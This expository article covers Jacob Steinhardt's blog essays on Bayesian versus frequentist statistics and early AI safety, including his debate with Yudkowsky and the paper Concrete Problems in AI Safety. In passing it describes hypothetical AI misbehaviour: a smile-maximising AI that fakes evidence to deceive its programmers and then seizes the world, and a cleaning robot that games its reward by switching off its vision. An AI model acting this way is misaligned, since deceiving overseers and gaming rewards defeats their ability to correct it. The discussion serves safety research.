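# Academically Interesting, Jacob Steinhardt's early blog on machine learning and AI safety

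## The blog, its author and the ideas its essays assume

Academically Interesting is a WordPress blog about statistics, machine learning and AI safety that Jacob Steinhardt kept as a PhD student in machine learning at Stanford University. In its best-known essays, he takes sides in the long dispute between Bayesian and frequentist statisticians. Others set out an early safety agenda for machine learning researchers and explain how a model can predict people's behaviour well but be wrong about what they value. On his Stanford page, Steinhardt called it an "expository blog" to distinguish it from a daily research log that he also kept, less faithfully. Even the most combative essay, *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics*, explains at length the mathematics it relies on.

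Steinhardt worked at Stanford with the computer scientist Percy Liang and wrote a thesis titled *Robust Learning: Information Theory and Algorithms*. He had published two papers on Bayesian models with Zoubin Ghahramani in 2011 and 2012, so he had worked with the approach he later argued against. During the PhD he also consulted part-time for the grant-making Open Philanthropy Project and coached for the USA Computing Olympiad. According to the same Stanford page, he planned to spend some time at Open Philanthropy and the AI company OpenAI after finishing, and then to join the statistics faculty of the University of California, Berkeley, in autumn 2019. In an interview with the AI company Imbue during his time at Berkeley, he said that one way he and his colleagues had measured the progress of AI systems was to test them on multiple-choice exams collected from 57 subjects. He later started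 another blog, Bounded Regret.

### The essays and their readers

The dates of the blog's first and last posts are uncertain. The earliest essay that certainly ran there is the *Fervent Defense* of February 2014, which carries a note that Steinhardt had cross-posted it from his blog. The latest is a post of 7 February 2017, written with Owain Evans, on inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer what an agent wants from what it does. Several other well-known pieces may also have run on the blog. They appeared on LessWrong, a forum for long essays on rationality and AI risk, or Steinhardt listed them on his Stanford page.

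| Essay | Date | Subject | Where it certainly appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Bayesians and Frequentists* | October 2012 | When to use which kind of statistics | LessWrong |
| *Another Critique of Effective Altruism* | By February 2014 | Weak habits of thought in a charitable movement | LessWrong |
| *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics* | February 2014 | The case against Bayesian methods as a default | The blog, LessWrong |
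| *The Power of Noise* | June 2014 | Whether randomness can improve a decision or an algorithm | LessWrong |
| *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems* | 24 June 2015 | A safety agenda for machine learning | The blog |
| *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* | January 2017 | Why good predictions can hide wrong inferences | The blog, AI Alignment Forum |
| *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | February 2017 | The same problem when the inference is about human values | The blog, AI Alignment Forum |
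| *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process* | December 2018 | How to choose what to work on next | Listed on his Stanford page |

Most of the surviving debate is on LessWrong, where some readers knew the subject well. In the comments on *Beyond Bayesians and Frequentists*, one reader pointed out that Steinhardt had conflated two theorems about the foundations of probability, and he corrected the text. Another was still waiting for the sequel Steinhardt had promised on what probabilities mean. He apologised and explained that a conference submission had to come first. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder and its most prominent advocate of Bayesian reasoning, wrote a hurried reply to the *Fervent Defense*.

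The blog's other audience was AI safety researchers. In 2018 Rohin Shah included *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* in a sequence of posts on the AI Alignment Forum about how machines might learn human values. Shah told general readers that they could skip it and urged anyone planning safety research in machine learning to work through it. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019), a paper on inferring people's goals when their biases are unknown, cites both 2017 posts at their WordPress addresses. The 2015 safety essay is cited in a better-known paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), but Steinhardt wrote that paper with Dario Amodei and four others, so the citation is poor evidence of how widely other researchers read the essay.

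The essay on effective altruism differs from the rest in subject. Effective altruists use evidence and numbers to work out how to do the most good with their money or careers. In *Another Critique of Effective Altruism*, Steinhardt complained that they settled too readily for safe options such as "earning to give" (taking a well-paid job in order to donate) and made confident claims based on thin research. His example of the latter was the cost of saving a life. The philosopher Peter Singer had put it at $200 in 2009, but within a few years the charity evaluator GiveWell was estimating up to $1,600 for one leading charity and expecting the figure to rise. Steinhardt also complained that the movement relied on a small set of quantitative tools and so undervalued what they could not measure, such as an organisation's competence or the indirect effects of its work.

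The replies were friendly but conceded little. One commenter pointed out that 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation most associated with earning to give, had published an article on why earning to give is often not the best choice. The same commenter asked how Steinhardt could know that intuition handles indirect effects any better than estimates do. Another reader quoted a later figure of $3,400.47 per child's life and defended it as a useful guide to the scale of good a donor could do. Steinhardt distrusted relying on a single toolkit in statistics as well as in charity. He later described the 2012 statistics essay as arguing for treating Bayesian and frequentist methods as a collection of tools, to use as each problem required.

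### The statistics, with one coin

The essays assume a fair amount of statistics, most of which can be introduced with a single coin. Suppose the coin lands heads with a fixed but unknown probability p, called its bias.

A Bayesian method begins with a prior, a probability distribution over hypotheses before seeing any data. Suppose a gambler thinks a coin is 90 per cent likely to be fair and 10 per cent likely to be loaded so that it lands heads 80 per cent of the time. She tosses it ten times and gets seven heads. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the data under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Her exact sequence of tosses had probability 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.00098, if the coin is fair, and 0.8⁷ × 0.2³, or about 0.00168, if it is loaded. The ratio of those two numbers, the likelihood ratio, favours the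 loaded coin by 1.7 to 1, which raises her probability that the coin is loaded from 10 per cent to 16. A friend who started at 50 per cent would reach 63 on the same tosses, so they would still disagree about which hypothesis is more likely. After 70 heads in 100 tosses, she would be at 96 per cent and her friend above 99, and the difference in their priors would hardly matter.

A frequentist method uses no prior. Strictly, the word refers to a school that treats probability as long-run frequency, but Steinhardt says in the *Fervent Defense* that he uses it for everything that is not Bayesian. Such methods typically offer a guarantee. For example, one can estimate p by the fraction of tosses that come up heads. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result, the chance that this estimate misses the true p by ε or more after n tosses is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). With ε at 0.05 and n at 738, the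 bound is just under 5 per cent, so the estimate is within five percentage points of the truth at least 95 times in 100, whatever the coin's bias. The 95 per cent describes how often the procedure succeeds over many repetitions. It is not the probability that this particular coin's bias is within five points of this particular estimate, which nobody can compute without a prior.

The phrase "whatever the bias happens to be" describes a worst-case guarantee. A method can also be judged by its average performance over the cases one expects to meet, and the two standards can recommend different estimates from the same tosses. Take 100 tosses with k heads. If every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely in advance, the estimate with the smallest average squared error is (k + 1)/102, as if the gambler had seen one extra head and one extra tail. Its typical error (the root of the mean squared error)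 is 4.0 percentage points averaged over all those biases, but 4.9 if the coin is fair. The estimate with the smallest worst-case error is (k + 5)/110, which has a typical error of 4.5 points for every coin. It is less accurate on average than the first estimate but more accurate for a fair coin. It is also the Bayesian answer for a different prior, one concentrated around fair coins, so the two kinds of method are less distinct than one might think from the debate over them.

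Hoeffding's inequality, in the form above, requires the tosses to be independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. Identically distributed means that the bias stays the same from toss to toss. Independent means that, for someone who already knows the bias, earlier tosses carry no information about later ones. Suppose instead that a faulty machine produces the tosses and repeats its previous result nine times in ten. Half the tosses still come up heads in the long run, but they arrive in streaks, so 738 of them carry about as much information about the long-run fraction of heads as 82 independent tosses would. The fraction of heads in those 738 tosses is off by more than five percentage points about a third of the time, compared with at most one time in twenty under the i.i.d. guarantee.

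Some weaker guarantees hold without the i.i.d. condition. They compare the learner only with the best predictor in a given set, which may itself predict poorly. The learner's regret is its total loss minus that predictor's total loss. Steinhardt's main argument in 2014 depends on methods that keep regret small even when an adversary picks the data.

Both kinds of statistician also have to choose a model family, the set of hypotheses that a method will consider. The gambler's model family had two hypotheses, while a larger one contains every fixed bias from 0 to 1. Steinhardt calls a model well-specified if some setting of its parameters matches the process that produced the data, and mis-specified if none does. For the faulty machine, even the larger family is mis-specified. Its best member, p = 0.5, gets the long-run fraction of heads right but predicts each toss no better than chance, although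 betting that each toss will repeat the last one would win nine times in ten.

The gambler can do even worse if the coin's true bias is 0.65, a value she never considered. If she sees 650 heads in 1,000 tosses and updates correctly by Bayes' rule from her original prior, she ends up about 36 million to one in favour of a fair coin. Yet 650 heads is more than nine standard deviations above the number expected from a fair coin. Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses in the family with one another, and 0.5 fits these tosses slightly better than 0.8 does. To find out that both fit terribly, she has to check directly how well each one fits.

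More tosses would only make her surer. This distinguishes mis-specification from overfitting, the more familiar failure in which a model with too little data fits the noise. Steinhardt's own example is a straight line fitted to points that lie on a quadratic curve. The best line depends on which stretch of the curve the points came from, so a line that predicts well on one stretch can fail badly on another, however many points there are. Adding a quadratic term fixes this, but it is much less clear what to add to a model of a person. A commenter on the 2018 repost doubted that any model of human behaviour could be well-specified unless it included every neuron in the brain.

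## The essays on Bayesian and frequentist statistics, 2012 to 2014

### Choosing a method by the problem

In *Beyond Bayesians and Frequentists* (October 2012), Steinhardt complained that opinions in his field on Bayesian and frequentist methods divided by age and by laboratory, and that each camp ridiculed the other, which looked to him more like politics than scholarship. Borrowing from the mathematician Andrew Critch, he split the dispute into three debates: whether degrees of belief should be probabilities, whether probabilities are degrees of belief rather than long-run frequencies, and which algorithm works better on a given problem. He added a fourth, about which methods are suited to engineering an AI. People tended to settle the philosophy first and choose their algorithms to match. Steinhardt thought they should keep the philosophical and practical questions separate, because the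 practical ones are easier to answer and someone with Bayesian views about belief may still have good reason to use frequentist tools.

Steinhardt recommended Bayesian methods when a good prior is available and good average performance is enough. He recommended frequentist methods when there is no way to get a good prior, or when performance has to be guaranteed, as with software that other people will run on data its author never sees.

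He illustrated the difference with a small game. One number from 1 to N is secretly bad. A player can name a number, in which case she loses 1 if it is bad and gains 1 otherwise, or she can pass and get nothing. With N at 100 and no reason to suspect any particular number, a Bayesian names one and expects to gain 0.98. A player who maximises her worst-case result passes, because any number she names might be the bad one. Steinhardt deliberately left out the option of drawing a number at random, which gains 0.98 on average whichever number is bad, but he returned to randomness two years later.

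In the comments, one reader asked whether a safe AI would need worst-case guarantees, and whether Bayesian methods were therefore the wrong tool for building one. Another objected that if the worst case covers all possible worlds, some of those worlds end in disaster whatever anyone does. Every action then has the same worst case, so comparing worst cases gives no reason to prefer one action to another. The reply, which appears to be Steinhardt's, was "Yup, exactly", followed by a concession that an AI would most likely need Bayesian ideas somewhere to work at all. Elsewhere in the comments, he said that if forced to take a position, he would call Bayes more correct and use frequentist ideas to make up for its weaknesses.

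### Two theorems in favour of Bayes

By February 2014 he was defending the frequentist side. *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics* lists eleven "myths" about the two schools and argues against each. The first is that Bayesian methods are optimal, a belief he traced to two mathematical results.

One argument for Bayesian statistics, the Dutch book argument, is that anyone whose betting prices break the laws of probability can be offered a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose a gambler will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if a coin lands heads, and 60 cents for a matching ticket on tails. A bookmaker can sell her both for $1.20, and because only one pays out, she loses 20 cents however the coin lands. Steinhardt accepted the mathematics but said he would rather spend his time matching reality than being consistent. He compared the argument to interrupting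 a trader whose program is about to make thousands of dollars to insist on checking that no subset of its trades loses money. One commenter thought that real trading firms would run that sort of check. Even so, consistency is a weak requirement. A gambler who prices heads at 90 cents and tails at 10 cents is consistent, but if the coin is fair, she will lose money over time by buying tickets on heads.

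The other result, the complete class theorem, concerns rules for turning data into decisions. Under suitable conditions, for any non-Bayesian rule there is a Bayesian rule that does at least as well in every possible state of the world. But many rules qualify as Bayesian, including poor ones. Someone who estimates every coin's bias as 0.9 without looking at any tosses is following a Bayesian rule, with a prior that puts all its probability on 0.9. No other rule beats hers in every state, because she is right if the bias is 0.9. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer a sensible prior to hers. Steinhardt argued that a frequentist criterion, such as minimising the worst-case error, picks out a particular rule, even when that rule is Bayesian for some prior.

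Steinhardt described Bayesian rules as local optima that might be far from the global one. A commenter objected that the theorem involves no notion of nearby rules, and that a best rule overall, if one exists, would have to be Bayesian. The objection is correct, and it undermines the wording of his reply to the second myth, that Bayesian methods are optimal apart from the computation they require. The commenter agreed with the underlying argument that knowing a better Bayesian rule exists does not help anyone find it.

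### A billion advisers at the racetrack

Steinhardt told readers that if they took in only one part of the essay, it should be Myth 5, the claim that frequentist methods need a correct model or i.i.d. data. His counterexample was online learning, in which a learner makes predictions one at a time and finds out after each one how badly it did.

Suppose N advisers each recommend a bet before every race, and a bettor who knows nothing about horses copies one adviser's bet. After the race, she learns how much she would have lost by following each adviser, on a scale from 0 to 1. Her regret after T races is her total loss minus the total loss of the adviser who has done best overall. The exponential weights algorithm, a standard method for keeping regret small, works as follows.

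1. Give every adviser a weight of 1 and fix a learning rate, η.
2. Before each race, draw an adviser at random, with probability proportional to weight, and copy that adviser's bet.
3. After the race, multiply each adviser's weight by exp(−η × that adviser's loss).
4. Go back to step 2 with the new weights.

In the comments, Steinhardt gave an equivalent update, multiplying by (1 + a)^(−loss), where η = ln(1 + a).

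The proof that this works uses the total weight, which starts at N. Each race multiplies the total by at most exp(−η × the bettor's expected loss in that race + η²/8). At the end, the total is at least the best adviser's weight, which is exp(−η × that adviser's total loss). Combining these bounds and taking logarithms shows that her expected regret is at most (ln N)/η + ηT/8. Setting η to √(8 ln N / T) minimizes this bound, which becomes √(T ln N / 2).

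With a billion advisers, ln N is about 20.7. The bound on total regret is then 102 after 1,000 races, or about 0.10 per race, and 322 after 10,000 races, or about 0.03 per race. (Steinhardt, using a different constant, wrote that it takes 28/ε² races to come within ε dollars per race.) The number of advisers has little effect on the bound. With only a thousand, it would be 0.06 per race after 1,000 races instead of 0.10. The proof assumes nothing about how the races turn out. They can be correlated, or someone who knows the algorithm can fix them, as long as he cannot foresee her random draws.

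The guarantee is relative to the best adviser. If the best of the billion loses 0.60 per race, the bettor may lose 0.63 without violating the bound. Steinhardt acknowledged this, saying that the guarantee is achieved "by measuring the error relative to the best model in the model family". Measuring error this way also avoids the decisive 2012 objection to the worst-case rule. In a world where nothing helps, every adviser does equally badly and regret is zero, so such worlds no longer determine the choice.

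The random draw in step 2 is important. A commenter considered two horses, A and B, that win alternately, and two advisers, one who always backs A and one who always backs B. Each adviser is right half the time. A bettor who always follows whichever adviser is ahead, tossing a coin when they are level, is right only a quarter of the time, because an adviser who is ahead is always wrong on the next race. Drawing an adviser at random by weight, and halving an adviser's weight after each mistake, raises this to 42 per cent, and gentler penalties bring it close to 50. Another reader said that a monkey choosing between the advisers at random would beat both bettors. The regret bound holds even for patterns that nobody thought of, whereas a sensible Bayesian would notice the alternation only if she had included it among her hypotheses.

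A different commenter asked what happens if the bettor includes every possible predictor. With two horses there are 2ᵀ possible sequences of bets, so ln N grows in proportion to T and the bound never falls below 0.59 per race, while tossing a coin loses only 0.50. Steinhardt agreed that one cannot compete with all of these "super-people" without further assumptions. The commenter concluded that choosing which models to include is much like choosing a prior, only cruder. This seems right, and it makes the two schools less different, though the frequentist still has a guarantee that holds when none of the models is true.

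Myth 6 extended the idea to all possible computer programs. Solomonoff induction, an idealised Bayesian predictor, uses these programs as its hypotheses and gives shorter ones more prior probability. Some of the blog's readers considered themselves Bayesians because of it. Steinhardt showed that an online learner can also compete with every program at once, with a penalty that grows with the program's position i in a numbered list. For a mixture that puts a share hᵢ on program i, the penalty is the sum of hᵢ log(i² hᵢ). For any mixture of the first 2ᵏ programs, roughly those with descriptions of k bits or fewer, this is at most k log 4. The learner's average error after T predictions then exceeds the mixture's by at most the square root of (k log 4)/T. For 20-bit programs and 10,000 predictions, this bound is about 0.05.

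Unlike the usual Bayesian justification, this guarantee does not require that a program produced the data. But the two approaches are closely related. Steinhardt noted that if the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the truth, the strategy that achieves the bound is ordinary Bayesian updating. The penalty also acts much like a prior that weights program i in proportion to 1/i². No one could run either version, because no procedure can determine which programs will ever produce an answer.

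Part of Steinhardt's argument still had support in the later LessWrong dialogue *On Frequentism and Bayesian Dogma*, where one participant calls bandit algorithms a "glorious frequentist achievement" and credits him with making the case for them. Bandit algorithms are online learners that receive feedback only on the option they chose, which makes their task a harder version of the racetrack problem. The same participant thinks frequentist theory is unlikely to produce anything else as fundamental as the sample mean.

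### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky got stuck on the mathematics of another of the essay's examples and did not go on to the argument about i.i.d. data. He objected more broadly that Steinhardt had treated Bayesianism as a set of algorithms. Yudkowsky meant by it a "coherent background epistemology", an account of what makes any inference correct. In his view, people can use whatever algorithms they like, and when a frequentist one works, there should be a Bayesian explanation of why. Steinhardt answered that he had once believed this too, but had gradually given it up as evidence accumulated that it was not the most productive way to see the world.

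He used the example that had held him up to test the disagreement. Someone picks 100 of a million coordinates at random, gives each a random value, sets the rest to zero, and publishes 10,000 random weighted sums of the result. The task is to recover the million numbers. A Bayesian knows the exact prior here, so her model is correct, but she cannot weigh all of the about 10⁴⁴² ways to choose the 100 coordinates. A standard frequentist method chooses, among the solutions that fit the sums, the one whose absolute values have the smallest total. A computer can find this solution efficiently, and it is exactly right with overwhelming probability.

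Yudkowsky suspected that the problem was intractable in general, which is true, though random instances like Steinhardt's are easy. He mainly argued that a clever way of finding the Bayesian solution is not an argument against Bayesianism. He would give up Bayesian epistemology only if shown a case where it gave the wrong answer even with unlimited computing power and well-calibrated prior knowledge. This standard explains why the Dutch book argument impressed him, since a method open to sure losses must be wrong somewhere, however much computing power it has. Steinhardt wanted a theory that helps people who have neither unlimited computing power nor reliable priors, so much of the thread consists of each man showing that the other's theory fails to meet a standard it was not meant to meet.

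Some other evidence goes against Yudkowsky's broader claim. A commenter who worked on causal inference described a method for detecting which variables are independent of each other, in a setting where he knew of nobody who could write down the probability of the data under the hypothesis, which Bayes' rule requires. Another reader sketched a Bayesian version for yes-or-no variables but admitted that it was "completely unscalable". In *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, Andrew Gelman, himself a leading Bayesian, and Shalizi challenge the idea that Bayesian inference is the same thing as rationality. They argue that the most successful Bayesian work fits better with a philosophy in which scientists propose a model, deduce its consequences, and test them against the data. Steinhardt's 2012 essay had recommended much the same combination, a Bayesian model with frequentist checks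 of the kind needed by the gambler who grew ever surer that a biased coin was fair.

Yudkowsky also posed a challenge involving a hypothetical self-improving AI that maximises smiles. In every case so far, it has produced smiles by making people happy. Once it is clever enough, it realises that its programmers have drawn the wrong conclusion from its behaviour, and it fakes evidence to keep them believing it. When its technology is advanced enough, it fills the universe with tiny smiley faces. Yudkowsky doubted that any guarantee based on past good behaviour could cover this. He tentatively proposed an AI that learns what its programmers value and asks them whenever its model is ambiguous.

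Steinhardt thought the case a poor test, since any proposed solution would need a great deal of hand-waving. He also expected that an agent anywhere near human intelligence would cope with a change of context, though a commenter pointed out that humans often fail to. He still sketched a solution, which was to give an online learner one more action, "query programmer", with a small fixed penalty such as 0.001. The learner will prefer to ask while it is at all unsure, and will begin to act alone as its uncertainty shrinks. He conceded that someone would still have to bound the regret of its other actions. Wei Dai, another reader, found the answer too short to understand.

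The regret bound covers one part of Yudkowsky's case. Because it needs no i.i.d. assumption, it still holds if the AI's behaviour changes. If the harm comes in small, visible, repeated losses, and some adviser in the set predicted it, the learner will shift its weight towards that adviser. The smile-maximiser meets none of those conditions. The bound of 322 over 10,000 races allows hundreds of total losses, but here a single one is fatal and leaves no later rounds to learn from. The algorithm also has to observe the losses, which this AI is falsifying. And regret compares advisers on the events that occurred, whereas an AI's early actions determine what happens next. Asking the programmers helps only if the learner is still highly uncertain when the dangerous moment comes, and the bound does not ensure that.

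So Yudkowsky's doubt was justified, although his own proposal had no guarantee either. A Bayesian AI asks about an ambiguity only if its prior gives both readings non-negligible probability. Steinhardt made a similar point in the same comment, that someone who assumes nothing has to allow that moving a speck of dust might destroy the universe, and that a prior only assigns this possibility a low probability. He thought it was still an open question which assumptions would justify confidence about actions that might have extreme and abrupt effects, and he worried that thinking like a Bayesian made the question look mostly solved.

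### Whether randomness can help

Yudkowsky had already objected to a step like step 2 of the racetrack algorithm in a post about a similar algorithm. He argued that noise never improves a method in principle, because wherever a randomised algorithm does well, a better deterministic one exists. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson disagreed, and in June 2014 Steinhardt took Aaronson's side in *The Power of Noise*.

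Steinhardt first granted Yudkowsky's core mathematical point. For someone who knows all the relevant probabilities, the better of two actions is at least as good as a coin toss between them, because the toss has an expected value midway between theirs. The dispute is therefore about people who do not know the probabilities, and Steinhardt made four arguments on their behalf.

Steinhardt's first point was that randomness is useful in ordinary decisions, and his main example was rock-paper-scissors. A player whose opponent has learned to predict her can stop losing by choosing each move with probability one third, which makes her expected score zero whatever the opponent does. If she instead plays rock half the time, scissors 30 per cent and paper 20 per cent, an opponent who notices can play paper every round and win 0.2 points per round on average. Yudkowsky had allowed for randomising against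 an "adversarial superintelligence", but Steinhardt pointed out that the opponent only has to be better at rock-paper-scissors. He also cited randomised trials, where assigning treatments at random keeps them from being correlated with anything the researchers failed to measure. One commenter replied that an ideal reasoner could use everything it knew to choose a more informative assignment. Perhaps it could, but researchers usually run a trial because they know too little to do that.

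His second argument came from software design. A program built to perform well on average for one distribution of inputs is hard to reuse, because nobody can check from a single input whether the distribution is right. Every program that calls it has the same restriction. Quicksort, for example, sorts a list by repeatedly picking an item and dividing the rest into smaller and larger ones. If it always picks the first item, it takes about 500 billion comparisons to sort a million entries that are already in order. If it picks at random, the expected number is about 25 million for any list of a million distinct entries.

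Yudkowsky appears to have asked, in a reply, when Steinhardt would ever refuse to use a pseudorandom generator (a deterministic program whose output looks random) if no intelligent adversary was involved. Quicksort, for example, works well with one. This is a fair objection to the idea that true randomness has some special power, but it doesn't undermine Steinhardt's advice, which was to make choices unrelated to the input. A programmer who uses a pseudorandom generator is still doing that. When there is an adversary, secrecy matters too. A reader of the 2012 essay had called it unfair to let an adversary read a deterministic program's code but not see a randomised program's coin tosses. Steinhardt answered that in practice people can hide their random numbers more easily than the rest of what they do.

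Steinhardt's third argument was that if randomness were obviously useless, it should be easy to prove that two classes of problems, P and BPP, are equal. P contains the yes-or-no problems that a deterministic algorithm can solve in time that grows at most polynomially with the size of the input. BPP is the corresponding class for algorithms that may make random choices but must be right with high probability on every input. Most complexity theorists expected the two classes to be equal, but in 2014 nobody had proved it. Equality would not make randomness useless, since a randomised algorithm could still be faster by a polynomial factor.

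Finally, Steinhardt pointed to problems that mathematicians had solved by thinking about random objects. They can often prove that a graph with some useful property exists by showing that a random graph probably has it, even when they cannot construct one. This is a weaker argument against Yudkowsky than the others, because such a proof amounts to counting the graphs that have the property, and nobody needs to make a decision at random. Random sampling is a more awkward case for a committed Bayesian. Markov chain Monte Carlo, which Steinhardt also cited, takes random steps through a probability distribution, and Bayesian statisticians rely on it to approximate answers that Bayes' rule defines but that they cannot calculate exactly.

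## The AI safety essays, 2015 to 2017

Steinhardt's exchange with Yudkowsky did not settle which assumptions would justify trusting a machine whose actions could have extreme effects. On 24 June 2015 he raised a broader version of the question with his own field in *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had recently published a bestseller on the dangers of AI, and ten million dollars had gone to research on making AI safe. Steinhardt wanted the people who built learning systems to explain their own views, and he began by explaining his.

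Steinhardt asked whether AI deserves the engineering care that goes into a bridge, and whether it needs further precautions. He answered yes to the first question, even for the systems of 2015. He answered "likely also yes" to the second for the long term, though he expected AI to be good for humanity overall.

### Ordinary engineering

Steinhardt thought that machine learning researchers wrote good software for training models but had no mature methods for engineering the trained models. He described these models as opaque, monolithic, fragile and poorly understood.

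A model is opaque when nobody can follow how its hundreds of thousands of parameters produce a prediction. Engineers could study its mistakes one at a time, but this took a lot of work even for a narrow system. A model is monolithic when changing one part may change how the rest behaves. Splitting a system into a chain of smaller models can make this worse, because each model is fitted to the inputs it was trained on, and improving one model changes the inputs to the next.

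As evidence that models are fragile, he cited a 2006 paper by Hal Daumé and Daniel Marcu. A program that picked out names in text was 92 per cent accurate on one dataset but 58 per cent accurate on another that looked much the same. This is an example of distribution shift, where the data a model is used on differs from the data it learned from. Researchers also understood models poorly and could say little in advance about when a model trained in one situation would work in another. Steinhardt expected few of his colleagues to dispute any of this, but he complained that they put far more work into extending what models could do than into fixing these problems.

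### Catastrophic risks

For his second question, Steinhardt considered only risks that could materially affect a large fraction of the world's population. He named five.

- Small groups could use AI to carry out large cyber-attacks.
- Terrorists or governments could build cheap autonomous weapons that are hard to detect, or such weapons could malfunction.
- A highly capable AI could gain power and do great harm in pursuit of too narrow a goal.
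- Automation could eliminate many jobs before governments had time to respond.
- People could lose the ability to understand or overrule the systems running their economies and governments.

The third resembles Yudkowsky's smile-maximiser, which Steinhardt had considered a poor test case a year earlier. He thought each risk unlikely but not implausible, and pointed out that the combined risk could be large. If five independent risks each had a 5 per cent chance, the chance of at least one would be about 23 per cent. Steinhardt gives no such estimates in the essay, so this part of the argument justifies looking more closely but does not show how worried to be.

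He also gave four reasons why an AI might be harder to control than a bridge. It may act like an agent, with so many possible actions that people fail to foresee how it will pursue a goal. It may learn so quickly that engineers have no time for trial and error. It will work in an open-ended domain, whereas engineers can check that a bridge will do its few jobs by measuring properties such as tensile strength. Finally, machine learning makes it easy for an AI to acquire knowledge but hard to acquire values.

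### Why wrong values are harder to correct

Steinhardt believed that this last difficulty was fundamental and would outlast the technology of 2015, because "the world might never 'tell' an AI that it learned the 'wrong values'". Suppose a household robot believes that glass does not break. It will eventually drop a tumbler, and its prediction will fail. But if the robot has learned to value a clear desk more than its owner's ability to find her papers, it can throw the papers away and predict exactly where they will end up, so no prediction error will reveal that its values are wrong.

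Steinhardt wrote that reality informs values weakly, rather than not at all, because the owner can complain. But people are often wrong about what they value, so their corrections will contain systematic errors. Learning from their behaviour has problems too, because people often act immorally and their values change over time.

The argument covers two failures. In the first, the robot knows that its owner wants her papers, but its objective ignores this. All its beliefs are true, and no evidence will change the objective. In the second, its objective is to do whatever she wants, but it is mistaken about what that is. Evidence can in principle correct this mistake, though nobody can observe her wants directly. Steinhardt's 2017 posts are about the second failure.

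The essay proposed five research directions. Two followed from the argument about values: algorithms that learn goals instead of having programmers write them, and a better theory of weakly supervised learning, in which the training data bear only indirectly on what is to be learned. Steinhardt wanted guarantees that a method would recover such hidden quantities under well-understood assumptions. He also proposed more transparent AI reasoning, studies of particular risks with economists and security experts, and formal verification, which means proving that a system meets a written specification. An obstacle to verification was that nobody knew how to define "correct" formally, even for a program that transcribes speech almost perfectly.

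### Replies on LessWrong

One LessWrong reader thought the problem was harder than the essay suggested. The reader argued that a utility function, which scores every possible outcome, must contain no errors if it is to be safe for a powerful AI to maximise, because the AI could eventually seek out any outcome the function overrates. Suppose an AI scores a million outcomes and gets only one wrong, rating a disaster as the best of all. If it can reach any outcome, it will choose the disaster. The requirement of no errors is too strong, since errors that never put a bad outcome at the top are harmless. But the reader was right that good average accuracy is not enough for a maximiser, which needs something closer to a worst-case guarantee.

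The same reader worried that competition would lead developers to neglect safety. A second reader replied that nobody wants extinction, so nobody would release a dangerous AI without being reasonably sure they could control it. The first answered that people bear only a small part of the cost of extinction. A selfish person might count it as no worse than their own death, valued at around $10 million, while the cost to society is at least quadrillions. Such a person would accept a 10 per cent risk of extinction to gain $1 million, but at a social cost of $1 quadrillion, that gain would justify a risk of only one in a billion. The second reader expected governments to regulate AI, as they do nuclear weapons, but this didn't address the difference in incentives. The essay had treated safety mainly as a research problem and said little about competition.

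A third commenter questioned whether transparency was achievable. A transparent vision system might explicitly model objects, lighting and camera positions, but researchers had tried roughly this, and opaque neural networks had "soundly beaten" their systems. The networks relied on shortcuts such as distinctive textures, so they could mistake a leopard-print sofa for a leopard. The commenter suggested that any system that accurate might have to be a huge collection of such shortcuts. This is a stronger argument against building systems from understandable parts than against interpretability research, which tries to explain opaque networks after training.

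### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

A year later, Steinhardt co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which presented a safety agenda that was easier for sceptical colleagues to accept. The paper is about accidents, meaning unintended harm from poorly designed systems, and it avoids superintelligence scenarios on the grounds that they can make the discussion needlessly speculative. Olah (2016), who announced the paper for Google in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, called most earlier discussion of AI risk "very hypothetical and speculative". The mood among researchers may explain this emphasis. Conn (2016) recalled in *Transcript* that researchers at four White House symposia that summer had often insisted on discussing only short-term issues.

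The paper uses a fictional office-cleaning robot to introduce five problems. The robot might knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way (a negative side effect), or switch off its vision so it sees no mess (reward hacking). It needs to learn what people would want it to throw away without asking them every time (scalable oversight). It should not try a wet mop on an electrical socket (safe exploration), or assume that what works in an office is safe in a factory (distributional shift).

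| Concern in the 2015 essay | Treatment in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* |
|---|---|
| Models fail on unfamiliar data | One of the five problems, distributional shift |
| An AI pursues too narrow a goal | Two problems, side effects and reward hacking |
| People give limited, unreliable information about values | Scalable oversight, with more emphasis on the cost of asking than on people's mistakes |
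| Fast learning leaves no time for trial and error | Safe exploration, which covers harm an AI does while it learns |
| Transparency and formal verification | Neither is among the five problems |
| Cyber-attacks, weapons and unemployment | Outside the paper's subject |

The paper mainly added detail that a researcher could act on, including proposed experiments and explanations of how obvious solutions fail. To prevent side effects, one could penalise the robot for any difference between the room now and the room at the start, but it would then try to stop other people from changing anything. One could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing, but suddenly doing nothing is dangerous for a robot carrying a heavy box. A third option is to penalise the robot's influence, using a standard measure of how precisely it can control its surroundings. By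 that measure, a button that cuts power to a million homes counts as a single bit, the same as any other on-off switch. This penalty might even lead the robot to break a vase so that it no longer has the option of breaking it later.

It is impossible to tell how much of this came from Steinhardt. He had already discussed machine learning with Chris Olah and Dario Amodei in the spring of 2015 (Open Philanthropy, *A conversation with Chris Olah, Dario Amodei, and Jacob Steinhardt*, 2015), so they may have influenced his essay as much as it influenced the paper.

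### The cyber-attack warning

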